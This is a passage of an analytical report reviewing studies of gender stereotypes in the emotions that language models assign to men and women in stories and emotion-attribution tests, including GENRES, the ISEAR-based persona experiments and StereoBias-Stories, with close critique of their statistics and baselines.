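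The third reference point is measured human behaviour, which shows whether a model exaggerates real differences. If women cried twice as often as men in a certain situation, and a model's heroines cried four times as often as its heroes in that situation, the model would amplify the stereotype even if human novelists did the same. This standard comes closest to testing whether a portrayal is accurate, but it is the hardest to apply. Researchers measure smiling in seconds of video and crying by the episodes people remember, and neither measure is easy to compare with written text.

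## When a model writes a man and a woman into one story, who gets more emotion words?

In stories with a man and a woman, five of six language models gave women more emotion words than men, and the sixth gave men more. These results come from GENRES, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) that Xu and Wang first posted in June 2025. The gaps are small compared with how much any two characters in a story differ, and the sixth model's result may come mostly from the extra sentences it gave men.

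### How GENRES works

Each of the 1,440 prompts names a man and a woman, describes their relationship and a situation, and comes with a picture. The model writes a profile of each character and a story about the two of them.

The relationships in the prompts follow a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorted social ties into four kinds. Communal sharing covers couples, relatives and close friends, such as a couple working through their taxes. Equality matching covers people who expect to contribute and receive equally, such as business partners who disagree about how to split their profits. In market pricing, one person pays the other, like the customer in one prompt who has a mild allergic reaction to a seller's homemade jam. In authority ranking, one person outranks the other, like a lab leader and a group member who argue over a missed deadline. The characters may be young, middle-aged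 or old.

Xu and Wang tried not to hint at who should play which part. A prompt might state that one character is the class monitor and the other is a classmate, but not which is which, so the model has to decide who is in charge. They picked names at random from a list and varied their order, in case a model favoured whoever came first. An image generator made the pictures, and two people had to approve each one. They rejected any in which clothes, posture or props made the relationship obvious or gave one sex a stereotyped role.

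To measure emotion, software counted words from the NRC lexicon in the sentences where each character was the grammatical subject.

### The gap in each model

The emotion-word gap (men's words minus women's) is negative where women got more:

| Model | Emotion-word gap | Men's sentences | Women's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −3.17 | 5.03 | 4.93 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −3.03 | 2.58 | 2.89 |
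| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.01 | 5.40 | 5.31 |
| GPT-4o | −1.55 | 4.84 | 4.81 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −0.45 | 2.53 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4.57 | 7.87 | 6.90 |

By this count, five models reproduced the stereotype and Gemini reversed it. However, all six date from 2024 or early 2025. Four were small models that anyone could download, and the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini, were commercial models available only through their makers.

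### How large the gaps are

A gap of three words is hard to judge without knowing how much two characters of the same gender differ. Xu and Wang also tested the four downloadable models on stories about two men or two women, for two of the four kinds of relationship. The average difference between the two characters, ignoring which had more, was about 14 emotion words in these stories and about 17 in stories about a man and a woman.

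One character usually gets much more emotional language than the other, whatever their sex, as expected when many of the prompts give one character more to be upset about. The gap of about three words between women and men in the Qwen and Phi-4 stories is less than a fifth of the typical difference of 17 between the two characters.

If the differences between the man and the woman follow a bell curve, an average gap of three words means the woman gets more emotion words in about 56% of stories and the man in about 44%. The equivalent figure for women's smiling in real life is about 61%. A reader would not notice such a small difference in a single story but might notice it across thousands.

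The lean is probably not due to chance. With differences of this size and 1,440 stories, chance would typically shift a model's average by about half a word. The gaps for Qwen and Phi-4 are five or six times as large as that. GPT-4o's gap is nearly three times as large, if its stories vary as much as those of the smaller models. Janus's gap is small enough to be due to chance.

The three-word gap in women's favour is too small to explain the rise from 14 to 17 words. Suppose a model gave every woman three extra emotion words. The difference would grow by three in stories where the woman already had more, but it would usually shrink by three where the man had more, so the typical difference would only rise from 14 to about 14.2. To raise it to 17 this way, the model would have to give every woman about 12 extra words.

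A likelier explanation is that stories about a man and a woman are more lopsided in both directions, with the woman far more emotional in some and the man in others. A model could produce this by following different stereotypes in different situations, such as an angry man in a dispute over money and a tearful woman in a quarrel between friends. These differences would partly cancel out, so the average gap would understate how much a character's sex matters. But a rise of three words in four small models is weak evidence for this, and the comparison is worth repeating with larger models and all four kinds of relationship.

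### Whether length explains the Gemini reversal

Gemini's men were the subject of almost one more sentence per story than its women. Xu and Wang's count does not correct for this. If men and women had equally emotional sentences, the gap would be:

gap from length = emotion words per sentence × (men's sentences − women's sentences)

A length difference of 0.97 sentences could produce Gemini's whole gap of 4.57 emotion words only if both sexes had about 4.7 emotion words per sentence. Gemini's women would then average about 32 emotion words a story, and its men about 37.

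The other results suggest that this much emotion in seven sentences is realistic. Characters in the four smaller models' stories averaged about four sentences, yet a man and a woman in the same story differed by about 17 emotion words. If the more emotional character typically had three times as many as the other, the two would average 17 each, or about 4.4 per sentence. At that rate, Gemini's women would have about 30 in seven sentences. If the words were split more evenly between the two characters, the rate would be higher. Xu and Wang also describe Gemini as one of the models that used the most emotional language overall.

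Length could therefore explain most or all of the reversal. If Gemini's women averaged 20 emotion words, length would explain 2.8 words of the gap, and a smaller reversal would remain. If they averaged 45, they would have more emotion words per sentence than Gemini's men, as the stereotype predicts.

The extra sentences for men appear mainly in stories where the characters have unequal roles. Gemini gave men about 1.5 more sentences than women in authority ranking and 1.4 more in market pricing, but only 0.7 more in communal sharing and 0.3 more in equality matching. Men apparently had more to do in Gemini's stories about bosses and customers, and their larger roles may explain why they got more emotion words.

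The same reasoning weakens two of the results that fit the stereotype, because Phi-4 and Janus gave women more sentences than men. At 4.7 emotion words per sentence, the extra sentences would account for about half of Phi-4's gap and nearly all of Janus's. These estimates are rough because the number of emotion words per sentence differs by model.

Length does not explain the gaps for the two Qwen models or GPT-4o. The men in their stories had slightly more sentences than the women but fewer emotion words, so correcting for length would widen the gaps slightly. These three models are the clearest cases of the stereotype in GENRES.

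Some evidence also suggests that Gemini really did reverse gender stereotypes. Xu and Wang measured what share of the personality traits in each profile concerned warmth, such as being friendly or caring. Women's profiles had the larger share in the other five models, but in Gemini men's did, by about three to four percentage points. Length cannot easily explain this, because the measure is a share rather than a count and comes from the profiles, not the stories. The reversal was strongest in equality matching and market pricing, which include many stories about work and business. Xu and Wang suggest that Gemini may have learned to overcorrect for stereotypes about professional women.

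Overcorrection might also have made Gemini's men more emotional. But warmth and emotion are different, since a calm nurse can be warm and a furious customer is emotional. The warmth result makes a real reversal in emotion more believable, though it doesn't show how much of the 4.57 words that reversal accounts for.

### Pictures, names and scoring

The pictures could have influenced the stories, because a model that sees a worried-looking woman may write about her worries. To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text, Xu and Wang also tested prompts with no picture and with a blank one. The main results already suggest that the pictures don't fully explain the gaps, since all six models received the same set and Gemini's gap was in the opposite direction from the other five.

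When Xu and Wang swapped the characters' genders to check for bias in the scoring, the differences kept their direction in 92% of comparisons. But this is weak evidence that the differences kept their size, because a gap that shrank from three words to half a word would still have the same direction.

The emotion-word gap has one advantage over several other measures in GENRES: it does not depend on a language model's judgment. Software counts the emotion words by looking them up in a list, so it gives the same result every time. For measures such as which character had higher status, Xu and Wang used three language models as judges, and the size of the gap often varied with the judge. In GPT-4o's stories, for example, the status gap ranged from 2 to 25 percentage points.

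### Whether the emotion is pleasant

A character can have many emotion words because she is delighted or because she is miserable. Xu and Wang used a classifier to label each character's sentences as positive or negative. Women had a larger share of positive sentences in four models, and the sexes were level in the other two:

| Model | Positive sentences, men | Positive sentences, women |
|---|---|---|
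| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7% | 56.9% |

Gemini gave men more emotion words but still wrote about women more positively, by about as much as GPT-4o did. Multiplying these shares by the numbers of sentences suggests that about three-quarters of the men's extra sentences in Gemini's stories were negative, so much of any extra emotion in its male characters is probably unpleasant.

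An average gap near zero can also hide differences between kinds of relationship. In Phi-4's stories, the share of positive sentences was 5.4 points higher for women than for men in communal sharing, but 1 to 3 points higher for men in the other three kinds. In GPT-4o's stories, the share was higher for women in all four, with the smallest gap in market pricing (1.6 points) and the largest in equality matching (6.5 points).

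Pleasant characters can be flat. The judges listed each character's good and bad traits, and Xu and Wang counted a character as psychologically rounded if it had both. Men were slightly more likely to be rounded. The difference was clearest in GPT-4o's stories, but even there the correlation between being male and being rounded was below 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4o's women seem somewhat nicer than its men and only marginally less complex.

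All six models more often made the woman the main character, whom Xu and Wang define as the one who does more to settle a conflict or lead the cooperation. This might help explain why women got more emotion words, since settling a conflict tends to involve apologies and reassurance. But Gemini also usually made the woman the main character, and its men still got more emotion words, so this role cannot be the whole explanation.

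### Newer models

Several story tests from 2026 include more recent models, but they don't measure how much emotion each character gets. For example, *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examines which gender GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 give to animals in stories.

The largest of these tests varied the child hearing the story, not the characters in it. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, for either a daughter or a son, and analysed 62,873 of them. It counted words per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to adjust for story length. Compared with stories for daughters, stories for sons had 6.7% fewer words about communion, which covers warmth and concern for others, and 14.4% fewer about being sociable. They had 8.5% more words about agency, such as acting and leading.

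These categories only partly overlap with emotion, and the counts cover every character in the story, so a warm story for a daughter might be about a boy. Still, the results give little reason to think that newer models have stopped reproducing gender stereotypes. Among models with enough stories to compare, the balance between agency and communion shifted most in stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any model in GENRES. Its ratio of agency words to communion words was about 49% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, compared with about 16% across all the models.

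Muthukumarana and colleagues also generated every story five times. In GPT-4.1's stories, words about communion were more common for daughters in all five rounds, but the difference in agency was so small that it changed direction between rounds. A gap as small as Janus's in GENRES might also change direction if the stories were generated again.

A more serious problem for any study that counts words is that the counts may not match readers' judgments, as their comparison with human readers shows. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one for a daughter and one for a son, and broadly agreed with one another. Their ratings of warmth matched the word counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was only 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability, so the ability count was almost useless for predicting which character or story seemed more capable. A count of emotion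 words could match readers' judgments as well as the warmth count or as poorly as the ability count, and only human readers can settle which.

Stories can also differ emotionally in ways that don't depend on the number of emotion words. *Insidious by Design* (2026), which examined how several models complete stories, found that male characters' plots centered on plans and projects, while those of female characters and characters of unclear gender centered on feelings and obligations to others. Mothers cried and embraced people, while fathers were stoic, and one had only a "slight upturn of the mouth that passed for a smile". The word "smile" could add to that father's emotion count, even though the sentence describes how little he shows. Close reading is better suited to such cases but too slow for thousands of stories. *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated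 Stories* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025) applied it to stories by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Specifying how emotional a character should be does not necessarily remove the stereotype. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 nano, write as men and women with assigned jobs and personality traits, one of which was high or low emotionality. In one example, Gemma, a small Google model, portrayed high emotionality as passion in a man and anxiety in a woman. Counting emotion words could miss this difference, because two such texts could contain the same number.

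## Which emotions do models assign to men and to women?

Emotion attribution means deciding what emotion a person feels in a described situation. When researchers told language models to answer as a man or as a woman, the models attributed anger and pride more often to men, and sadness, fear and hurt more often to women. This resembles common beliefs about the sexes. A later test, in which models read descriptions of people and could name several emotions for each, showed no clear difference, though it could easily have missed one.

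### One event, one emotion

Most later work starts from a test in *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 7,586 short descriptions of real events from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), in which about 3,000 university students in 37 countries described times when they had felt particular emotions. They first gave each model a persona prompt, which told it to answer as a man or a woman. They then showed it an event, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", and asked it to name, in one word, the main emotion it would feel in that role.

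The researchers used three wordings of the persona prompt and five models: GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. This produced 7,586 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 227,580 answers in January and February 2024, of which 212,936 remained after the researchers removed those longer than one word. These are the totals for some of the most common emotions:

| Emotion | Given to men | Given to women |
|---|---|---|
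| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Hurt | 292 | 2,062 |

The male and female personas faced the same events, so the differences must come from the persona. The models always gave their most likely answer, which makes the results repeatable but exaggerates slight preferences for one answer over another.

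All five models leaned the same way on anger and sadness, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Anger, men | Anger, women | Sadness, men | Sadness, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 2,812 | 2,034 | 769 | 972 |
| Llama2-13b | 2,375 | 877 | 684 | 1,562 |
| Llama2-70b | 3,270 | 645 | 1,265 | 2,987 |
| Mistral-7b | 3,109 | 2,608 | 2,618 | 3,425 |
| GPT-4 | 1,607 | 878 | 1,550 | 1,689 |

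Llama2-70b assigned anger to men five times as often as to women, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4 and 1.2 times for Mistral. GPT-4 assigned sadness to men and women nearly equally. Among the Llama models, the gap in anger grew with size. GPT-4 was the most capable of the five models but had a smaller gap than the two larger Llamas, so greater ability does not always come with a wider gap.

A one-word answer shows which emotion a model assigns but not how strong it is. A furious man and a slightly irritated one both count as one case of anger. Because every persona gets one emotion per event, men and women also end up with almost the same total, whatever the model has learned. The test therefore cannot show whether models treat women as more emotional overall.

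### How the answers differ

When the models assigned anger to men, they also assigned it to women 53% of the time. In the other cases, they tended to assign women sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. If the 53% is a share of answers, it amounts to about 7,000 answers, which is nearly all the anger assigned to women. That would mean the models hardly ever assigned anger to women in situations where they did not also assign it to men.

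Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues interpret the shift as a loss of agency, because anger makes a person want to act and sadness implies helplessness. This fits the figures for hurt and fear, but it fits disappointment less well. They group disappointment with anger, as a feeling of having deserved better, yet the models assigned it to women more often than to men (6,441 times versus 5,567).

The models assigned joy more often to women and pride more often to men, but the combined totals for the two emotions were similar, at 7,912 for women and 7,690 for men. Part of the difference in joy probably arises because the models treated the same events as happy for both sexes but called some of the men proud where they called the women joyful.

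The researchers also asked for short explanations. When told to answer as a man, Llama2-7b said that an argument with a dear person would cause anger, because "my natural instinct would be to defend myself". When told to answer as a woman, it said sadness, because the argument might have damaged the relationship. The woman who actually had this argument reported anger.

Even when a model assigned the same emotion to men and women, its explanations could differ. Asked about someone who discovers they have thought only of themselves, GPT-4 answered surprise for both sexes, but it explained the woman's surprise by saying that women are expected to be nurturing. A model's explanation shows which ideas about men and women it will put into writing, though it doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer.

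### Whether the prompts invite the stereotype

Some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts. In one, the model was instructed to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and in another, that it was critical to stay true to the role's characteristics. The only characteristic given was the person's sex. An actor told only to "play a woman, and stay true to the role" would probably also fall back on a stereotype.

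The third, milder wording asked the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. The published totals combine all three wordings, so they do not show whether the milder one produced a smaller gap. A fairer test of everyday use would indicate the person's sex only in passing, as in "Anna had a serious argument with a friend", and then ask how she felt.

### How one model misjudged anger and sadness

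Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues next checked answers against the emotions that the survey's respondents had reported. They limited Llama2-13b to the seven emotions in ISEAR (anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness and shame) and calculated two measures for each. For anger, they are:

precision = events correctly labelled anger ÷ all events the model labelled anger

recall = events correctly labelled anger ÷ all events that had caused anger

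Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. Dividing recall by precision shows how often the model used a label compared with how often it should have:

| Emotion and persona | Precision | Recall | Times used per 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 0.51 | 0.93 | 182 |
| Anger, woman | 0.81 | 0.49 | 60 |
| Sadness, man | 0.85 | 0.88 | 104 |
| Sadness, woman | 0.46 | 0.98 | 213 |

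For every 100 events that had caused anger, the model answering as a man correctly identified 93, but it also answered "anger" for 89 events that had caused something else. Answering as a woman, it identified only 49 and wrongly answered "anger" for about a dozen others. The woman persona overpredicted sadness instead, wrongly giving that answer about 115 times for every 100 events that had caused it.

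The model missed half of women's anger but recognised 88% of men's sadness. It used "sadness" for men about as often as it should have, but used "anger" for them far too often.

### Whether the pattern departs from real experience

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude from these errors that the models' answers reflect stereotypes and not the lived experience of men and women. The evidence supports only part of this conclusion, because the ISEAR survey asked each respondent for one event for each of the seven emotions. A woman who loses her temper every day would contribute one angry event, the same as a woman who loses it once a year. The survey therefore contains about as much anger as sadness for both sexes, and its counts don't measure how often men or women feel either.

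This design penalises a model for using any real difference between the sexes. Suppose that 60% of women who quarrel with a friend feel mainly sad and 40% feel mainly angry. A model that answered "sadness" for every such woman would be right 60% of the time. But if the survey included equal numbers of women's quarrels as examples of sadness and of anger, the same answer would be right only half the time. ISEAR also cannot support the researchers' claim that models "severely amplify" the difference between men and women, because its data do not show how large the natural difference is.

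The errors show that Llama2-13b gave too much weight to the person's sex and too little to the event. The descriptions of angry events usually contained enough clues to identify the anger, since the model recognised 93% of them when answering as a man. Even a real difference between the sexes would not justify missing half of them when answering as a woman.

ISEAR contains some evidence of a real difference. *Gender and Culture Differences in Emotion* (Fischer, Mosquera and colleagues, 2004) compared men's and women's answers for six emotions. Overall, women reported experiencing and expressing more "powerless" emotions, such as sadness and fear, and men reported more "powerful" ones, such as anger. Each respondent described one event per emotion, so "more" must mean more intense or more openly shown, not more frequent. This summary also combines feeling with showing, so it does not establish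 that men felt anger more intensely.

Many events cause a mixture of emotions. If women's sadness is more intense on average, sadness will more often be the main emotion for a woman than for a man in the same situation, so an accurate model might lean slightly toward the stereotype. But Llama2-70b's answers would imply that men are five times as likely as women to name anger, which is much harder to believe. The best test would be to ask many men and women how they would react to the same events, as Hess and colleagues did, and then ask the models about those events.

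### Adding a nationality

A later study, *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern with other models and personas. The researchers also used ISEAR events, but told four models (Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini) to answer as a person from one of 110 countries. Nationality alone could change the answer. For a big fight with one's parents, Gemma assigned anger to an American and sadness to a Zambian.

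When the researchers added "male" or "female" to the persona and limited the answers to ISEAR's seven emotions, the models attributed anger and shame more often to men, and sadness and fear more often to women. These results are averages across the four models, so it is unclear whether each model followed this pattern. The researchers cite a Bangla-language study by Sadhu and colleagues (2024) as further evidence that attributions vary with gender.

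Shame is the exception, because people often see it as a sign of weakness and so might expect to find it in women. The models in the 2024 test had divided it almost equally, with 5,053 cases for men and 4,933 for women. Joy also differed between the studies. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the models assigned it about equally to both sexes, which they count as unbiased. But pride was not among the seven permitted answers, so a model that would otherwise assign pride to men and joy to women would have had to answer "joy" for both.

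Kamruzzaman and colleagues also report how often the models matched the emotions of real respondents in 16 countries. In 15 of them, adding "male" to the persona raised accuracy for anger by exactly 0.05. Separate measurements rarely agree so closely, so these accuracy figures are a poor basis for any conclusion.

### Reading emotions from descriptions

Herbert and colleagues asked models to judge somebody else's emotions, rather than to imagine being a man or a woman as in the persona tests. They started with software-generated captions of 1,000 photographs of people, which described who the person was, where they were and what they were doing. They then wrote a male, a female and a neutral version of each caption. Six models labelled each version with any number of emotions from a list of 26. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 (70B), Mistral-7B and the very small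 TinyLlama.

For each emotion, the researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the difference in how often a model gave that label to men and to women was larger than chance would likely produce. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant difference for any emotion. GPT-4o mini showed one for doubt or confusion, Mistral for pleasure, and Llama for anticipation and sensitivity. No model showed a significant difference for anger or sadness.

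Herbert and colleagues found bias on at least one emotion in three of the six models, which is half, although they conclude that most are biased. The evidence for bias even in those three is weak, because only four of the 155 tests gave significant results. They counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so unbiased models would be expected to produce about eight significant results if the tests were independent.

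This does not prove that the models were unbiased. Each caption appeared in a male and a female version, but the test ignored this pairing, which made it less able to detect bias. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, a model labeled 100 of the men sad, and labeled their female counterparts and 20 other women sad. The label would differ in 20 pairs, always in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Yet the chi-square test would find no significant difference between 100 and 120 cases in 1,000.

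Anger may also have been too rare to test. In a later part of the study, one specially trained model found anger in only 20 of the 1,000 captions, and another found it in 17. If the main test produced similar numbers, even a ratio as large as GPT-4's 1.8 to 1 would probably not have been statistically significant.

When a model can choose several emotions, the number of labels it chooses is a rough measure of how much emotion it assigns to men and to women. Five of the six models gave women more labels, but the differences were tiny. The largest was Mistral's, with 3,008 labels for women and 2,920 for men, or 3% more. The sixth model, TinyLlama, gave men 1.4% more. The measure is rough because some labels, such as "engagement", are hardly emotions, and a label does not show how strong the feeling is.

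Several things might explain why the captions did not reproduce the pattern of angry men and sad women. A caption often describes what a person is visibly doing, which leaves less to guess than a statement that someone had an argument. The model could also list both anger and sadness instead of choosing one, and the prompt did not tell it to stay true to a gender. Newer training might have helped too, but the studies changed all of these at once, so they cannot show which mattered.

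### Prompting and fine-tuning

Herbert and colleagues also tried to make Mistral treat men and women more alike. In three of their methods, they changed only the prompt, by telling the model to disregard any gender bias, showing it a pair of examples in which a man and a woman had the same emotions, or asking it to explain its reasoning before answering. The fourth method was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They took 100 new captions and gave the male and female versions of each the same emotion labels, so the training rewarded identical answers.

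| Method | Emotions with a significant difference, out of 26 | Labels per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 3.0 |
| Told to disregard bias | 1 | 3.2 |
| Shown paired examples | 5 | 5.2 |
| Asked to reason first | 1 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 5.7 |

The original model showed a significant difference in one of 26 tests, about what chance alone would produce, so it had no clear bias to remove. The drop to zero after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning can remove the bias and prompting cannot. Better evidence for fine-tuning is that the average chi-square value, which grows as the answers for men and women diverge, fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, so the answers probably did become more alike. The paired examples seem to have widened the difference.

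In a workshop paper from February 2026, Herbert and colleagues describe the same study with two different fine-tuning procedures. One used only emotion labels. The other first trained the model to consider "man" and "woman" equally likely when it guessed a person's sex from the caption and emotions. Both removed all significant differences between men and women, but the resulting models were useless because they assigned nearly every emotion to everyone. They gave the average caption 20 or 21 of the 26 labels and never chose "anger". Neither version of the study checked the answers against the labels that human annotators had given the photographs, so even the more selective fine-tuned model may have become less accurate.

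In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men. They tested both on the 1,000 captions with the person's sex removed. The copy trained on women assigned suffering to 79 captions and sympathy to 544, compared with 20 and 403 for the copy trained on men. The copy trained on men assigned fear more often (59 captions against 23), which is the opposite of the stereotype. The two copies did not differ significantly on anger or sadness.

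A small amount of training can clearly shift a model's emotional vocabulary, but this experiment does not show that the sex of the people in the photographs caused the shift. Two random sets of 200 photographs will contain different scenes, and one set may have included more frightening ones. Training two copies of the model on different sets of photographs of women would show how much the answers vary because of the scenes alone.

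### Emotions of writers and readers

A model can also treat men's and women's emotions differently when it isn't given the person's sex. Smirnov and colleagues, whose programs missed more emotion in posts by men, call their estimate a lower bound because the gap might be larger if models were given each writer's sex. But the gap could also shrink, since a model given that information might label anger in men's posts more readily and so miss less of it.

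In another test, GPT-4o had to guess whether a man or a woman had written a review. According to *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), when the prompt did not mention emotion, it guessed "woman" for at least 90% of both men's and women's reviews, and its accuracy was about 52%, close to chance. When the prompt drew attention to emotion, it guessed "woman" for 86% of the women's reviews and 62% of the men's, and its accuracy rose to about 62%. It associated women's emotion with vulnerability and relationships, and men's with aggression and directness. These associations match the stereotype, but the higher accuracy means that the emotional cues also contained some information about who had written the reviews.

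Models also use different emotions when writing for men and for women. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined messages about climate change that models wrote for each group. Llama 3.3's messages for women contained more caring and sadness than its messages for men. GPT-4o's contained more gratitude when written for women and more approval when written for men. The detailed results list only statistically significant differences, so they do not show how many emotions had no significant difference. The messages were also meant to persuade, so their emotions are not necessarily the ones the models attribute to women. A writer might put more sadness into a message for women because they expect women to respond to it, without believing that women are sadder.

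## When a story calls for an emotional character, does the model choose a woman?

In the main published test, language models reliably included more women when asked for a story about someone sensitive or empathetic, but not when asked for one about someone over-emotional. However, the test has no sound baseline for "no effect" and does not record which character is emotional.

### The number of women and their emotions

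How often a model makes women emotional and how often its emotional characters are women are separate matters. Suppose a model writes 100 stories with one character each, 80 men and 20 women, and makes 20 of the men and 10 of the women emotional. Half the women are emotional but only a quarter of the men, so the model reproduces the stereotype. Yet two-thirds of its emotional characters are men, simply because it wrote so few women. In general:

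women per man among emotional characters = (women ÷ men) × (share of women who are emotional ÷ share of men who are emotional)

Here that is (20 ÷ 80) × (0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 0.5, or one emotional woman for every two emotional men. If the model instead writes 80 women and 20 men and makes a quarter of each group emotional, it will produce four emotional women for every emotional man, even though its women are no more likely than its men to be emotional.

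GENRES avoided this problem by putting one man and one woman in every story. A test that lets the model choose the character's sex has to measure how often the model writes women when the prompt doesn't mention emotion.

### How StereoBias-Stories works

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, created StereoBias-Stories, a collection of 148,082 children's stories written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This report calls those three R1-7B, R1-32B and R1-70B, after their sizes. Every prompt asked for a story of one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. Some prompts asked for nothing more. The others added one, two or six attributes from a list of 28 (25 personality traits and three kinds of ending).

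Masoudian and colleagues used earlier psychological research to label 12 attributes as stereotypically female, including "over-emotional", "sensitivity" and "empathetic", and another 12 as stereotypically male, including "emotionally suppressed" and "aggressive". They labelled the remaining four as neither.

They then counted gendered words in each story using a list of about 14,000, which includes names as well as words such as "he" and "madame". From these they calculated:

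gap = male share of gendered words − female share of gendered words

shift = the story's gap − the average gap in the same model's stories without an attribute

A story with nine male words and three female ones has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its gap is 0.50. GPT-4o's stories without an attribute had an average gap of 0.43, meaning that about 72% of their gendered words were male. If GPT-4o wrote the example story, its shift would be +0.07, slightly towards men. Three of the other four models also wrote mostly about males when given no attribute, with gaps from 0.39 to 0.47. R1-7B was nearly balanced, at −0.06.

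To test whether the models followed the stereotypes, Masoudian and colleagues calculated how often the shift went in the expected direction, towards women for a female attribute and towards men for a male one. They treated 50% agreement as chance. The average across all models and attributes was 60%, and GPT-4o had the highest figure, 65%.

For "over-emotional", the average was only 51%, with GPT-4o at 47% and R1-70B at 68%. By the 50% standard, most of the models did not connect being over-emotional with women, and GPT-4o leaned very slightly the other way. The averages were higher for "emotionally suppressed" (60%, with GPT-4o at 89%), "sensitivity" (66%) and "empathetic" (70%).

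### Why 50% is the wrong benchmark

The 50% standard is appropriate only if half of a model's plain stories, those written without an attribute, fall on each side of their own average, and they may not. For example, if every plain story by GPT-4o had only male or only female characters, 71.6% would have to be all male and 28.4% all female to produce the reported gap of 0.43 (0.716 − 0.284 = 0.432). Every all-male story would be above the average and every all-female story below it, so the plain stories would score 72% agreement for any male attribute and 28% for any female one.

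On this assumption, GPT-4o's 47% for "over-emotional" is a shift of about 19 points towards women, although it first looked like a slight lean towards men. Its 89% for "emotionally suppressed" is a shift of 17 points towards men, less than half as large as it first seemed. GPT-4o mini's 61% for the same attribute would become a shift towards women, because its plain stories would already have scored 73%.

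The assumption is extreme, because some stories surely contain both sexes, but it is not absurd for stories this short. Masoudian and colleagues print five example stories. Four have characters of only one sex, and the fifth is about a sister and brother. The right benchmark for female attributes is therefore probably below 50%, though perhaps not as low as 28%. Masoudian and colleagues could settle this by reporting what percentage of plain stories fall below the average for plain stories.

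### Comparing one attribute with another

Another problem with the plain stories is that only the prompts with attributes asked for stories "about humans". Many stories for three-year-olds are about animals, and models seldom make animals female. GPT-4o's average gap fell from 0.43 in plain stories to 0.28 in stories with one attribute. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that adding an attribute reduces bias, but the gap may have shrunk just because the models replaced some male animals with people.

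Comparing stories with different attributes is safer, since all of their prompts asked for humans. The next table converts the agreement figures into the percentage of stories that lean female, meaning that their share of female words is larger than in the model's average plain story. For a male attribute, this percentage is 100% minus the agreement. The last column averages all 24 attributes labeled male or female.

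| Model | Over-emotional | Emotionally suppressed | Sensitivity | Empathetic | Average attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 11% | 75% | 87% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 39% | 57% | 78% | 46% |
| R1-70B | 68% | 53% | 88% | 79% | 50% |
| R1-32B | 47% | 43% | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| R1-7B | 46% | 51% | 44% | 43% | 44% |

"Over-emotional" had almost no effect in four of the five models. GPT-4o's stories leaned female 47% of the time with this attribute and 48% of the time with the average attribute, so its apparent shift towards women may have come from asking for humans, or from adding any attribute at all. Only R1-70B clearly associated the trait with women. With this attribute, its stories leaned female 18 percentage points more often than its average, about four times the error expected from a sample of 122 stories.

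GPT-4o associated hiding emotion with men. Only 11% of its "emotionally suppressed" stories leaned female, 36 points lower than for its "over-emotional" stories. The difference was 15 points for R1-70B and 10 for GPT-4o mini. With about 110 stories per attribute, a 10-point difference could be due to chance.

Every model except R1-7B wrote more women into its stories when asked for sensitivity or empathy. Human readers rated R1-7B's stories lowest for how well they expressed the requested attribute. Sensitivity and empathy involve responding to other people, but "over-emotional" doesn't imply kindness or specify an emotion. It could describe a boy who throws his toys in a rage or a girl who can't stop crying. If a model associates rage with boys and tears with girls, the two associations could cancel out, and the attribute would seem unrelated to sex.

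"Emotional" can also mean too emotional, which is a criticism. Developers may have trained their models to avoid insulting women, and a model could learn from this to avoid portraying women as over-emotional while still portraying them as warm and easily moved. The results for GPT-4o fit this explanation, but the study did not test it.

### Which character is emotional

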